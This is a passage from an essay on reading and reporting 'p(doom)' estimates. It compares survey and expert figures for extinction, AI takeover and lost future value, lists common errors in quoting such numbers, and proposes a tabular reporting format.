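The gap between the researchers AI Impacts surveyed and the people at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security is easier to interpret, because both groups estimated extinction or permanent disempowerment. The summit's mean was 34 per cent for the period before 2100, nearly 20 points higher than the 14.4 per cent mean for the 100-year version of AI Impacts' question. Between 2023 and December 2024, the mean for AI Impacts' general question rose by about 2 points. If the researchers' 100-year answers rose by the same amount, the gap would still be about 17 or 18 points.

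Most of the remainder probably comes from who attended the summit. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports the summit's results, noted that people who think advanced AI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. People who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. But the summit's question also covered causes other than AI, and researchers may have become more worried since 2024, so we can't attribute the whole remainder to attendance.

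Sometimes we can see from an estimate's parts that definitions explain very little of its difference from another estimate. One critic of *What We Owe the Future* thought MacAskill's 3 per cent for takeover was far too low and gave 35 per cent. He got this figure by putting his own probabilities on Carlsmith's six claims, with a deadline of 2100. The first five imply a 37 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment. The sixth is a judgment about value, and his 95 per cent for it, which he defended partly by citing Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, lowers the total to 35. If we leave out that judgment and compare disempowerment with takeover, the gap gets slightly wider, so the two disagree about what AI systems will do.

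### Common errors

People often quote a p(doom) without saying what event it refers to. *On AI Doom*, a blog post, lists a 25 per cent chance of a "really, really bad outcome" from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, next to a 20 per cent chance of human extinction from Elon Musk. It then gives 50 per cent for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 10 per cent for the median AI researcher, without naming a new event for either. A really bad outcome could leave people alive, so Amodei's probability of extinction could be anything up to 25 per cent, and may be lower than Musk's.

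*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Naming the event rules out some misunderstandings, but a reader still needs to know how much value has to be lost. Different definitions could in principle explain the whole gap, because the same person could be almost certain of a drastic loss and almost certain that nobody will die. We would have to know whether the two researchers expect AI systems to behave in the same way before attributing the gap to definitions.

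Averaging estimates of different events makes the problem worse. The average of Christiano's three headline figures is about 29 per cent, which isn't his probability for any event. The average of Musk's and Amodei's figures has the same defect, but it is harder to notice because the figures come from different people. A better way to combine a list of estimates is to group them by event first and average only within each group.

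Another mistake is to answer a high estimate of lost value with a low estimate of extinction risk. If someone says we should expect to lose 90 per cent of the future's value, replying that superforecasters put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent doesn't contradict them. MacAskill could accept a 1 per cent risk and still expect nearly all the value to be lost. A good reply would have to argue that futures in which humanity survives will be much better than he thinks.

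A writer who agrees with low extinction estimates can also read too much into them. MacAskill defines Surviving as avoiding a near-total loss of value, and says the view that its probability is above 80 per cent seems widely held. In a footnote to the series, Forethought supports this by citing AI Impacts' survey, the tournament and a set of Metaculus questions. If extinction leaves no valuable successor, someone who puts extinction at 3 per cent can put Surviving at 97 per cent at most. That doesn't show they would put it above 80, because they might also expect worthless futures with survivors. MacAskill's cut-off is strict enough that few futures with survivors would count as a near-total loss, so he may well be right about what people believe, but the argument needs that extra step.

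### Reporting your own view

A useful report gives separate figures for deaths, control and value. For deaths, it states the number or share of people who would have to die. For control, it states that the estimate includes every permanent loss of power, even under benevolent AI systems, and whether it also includes extinction. For value, it gives the threshold and the baseline for measuring the loss, and states whether mistakes by human rulers count. All three figures need a date, a cause and any conditions.

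The value figure should come in two versions, one assuming that value is fragile and one assuming that it is robust, along with how likely you think each is. Someone with the beliefs in the five-outcome example, who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that value is fragile and otherwise expects the robust case, could report:

| Estimate | If value is fragile | If value is robust | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
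| Everyone dies | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Everyone dies or AI systems rule permanently | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Loss of more than half of the best feasible value, including through human mistakes | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| Expected fraction of the best feasible value lost | 53.4% | 25% | 33.5% |

Readers who disagree about fragility can replace the 30 per cent with their own figure and keep the rest, and those who care only about survival can use the first row. If this person reported only the overall 22 per cent, readers might think it measured the same risk as the 20 per cent for loss of control, because the two figures are so close.

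The first two rows are the same in both columns because this person thinks fragility has no indirect effect. If you think AI systems would be more likely to seize power because they would find a human future worthless, those rows should differ too. Your estimate should state this effect, because readers will otherwise assume that your prediction about AI behaviour stays fixed. If you give any real weight to futures worse than extinction, their probability should be on a separate line.

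Publishing the inputs also lets other people check the arithmetic. *The case for trying to make good futures better* assumes a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future if we survive, and it values every other surviving future at 1 per cent of a near-best one. It equates the loss from extinction risk with a 1.9 per cent fall in the odds of a near-best future. On those inputs, a surviving future is worth 0.109 on average, so a 10 per cent risk of extinction reduces expected value by about 0.011. Lowering the chance of a near-best future by one percentage point reduces it by about 0.009, so the equivalent fall is about 1.2 points. The correction slightly strengthens the essay's conclusion that missing the best futures matters more than extinction.

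It also helps to say how firm the numbers are. Christiano told readers to treat his as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. He said only the 15 per cent for takeover by systems people build was related to his work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. With numbers this rough, his 22 per cent for takeover and 20 per cent for mass death are effectively equal, but they describe different events, and only half of each probability comes from cases where both happen.
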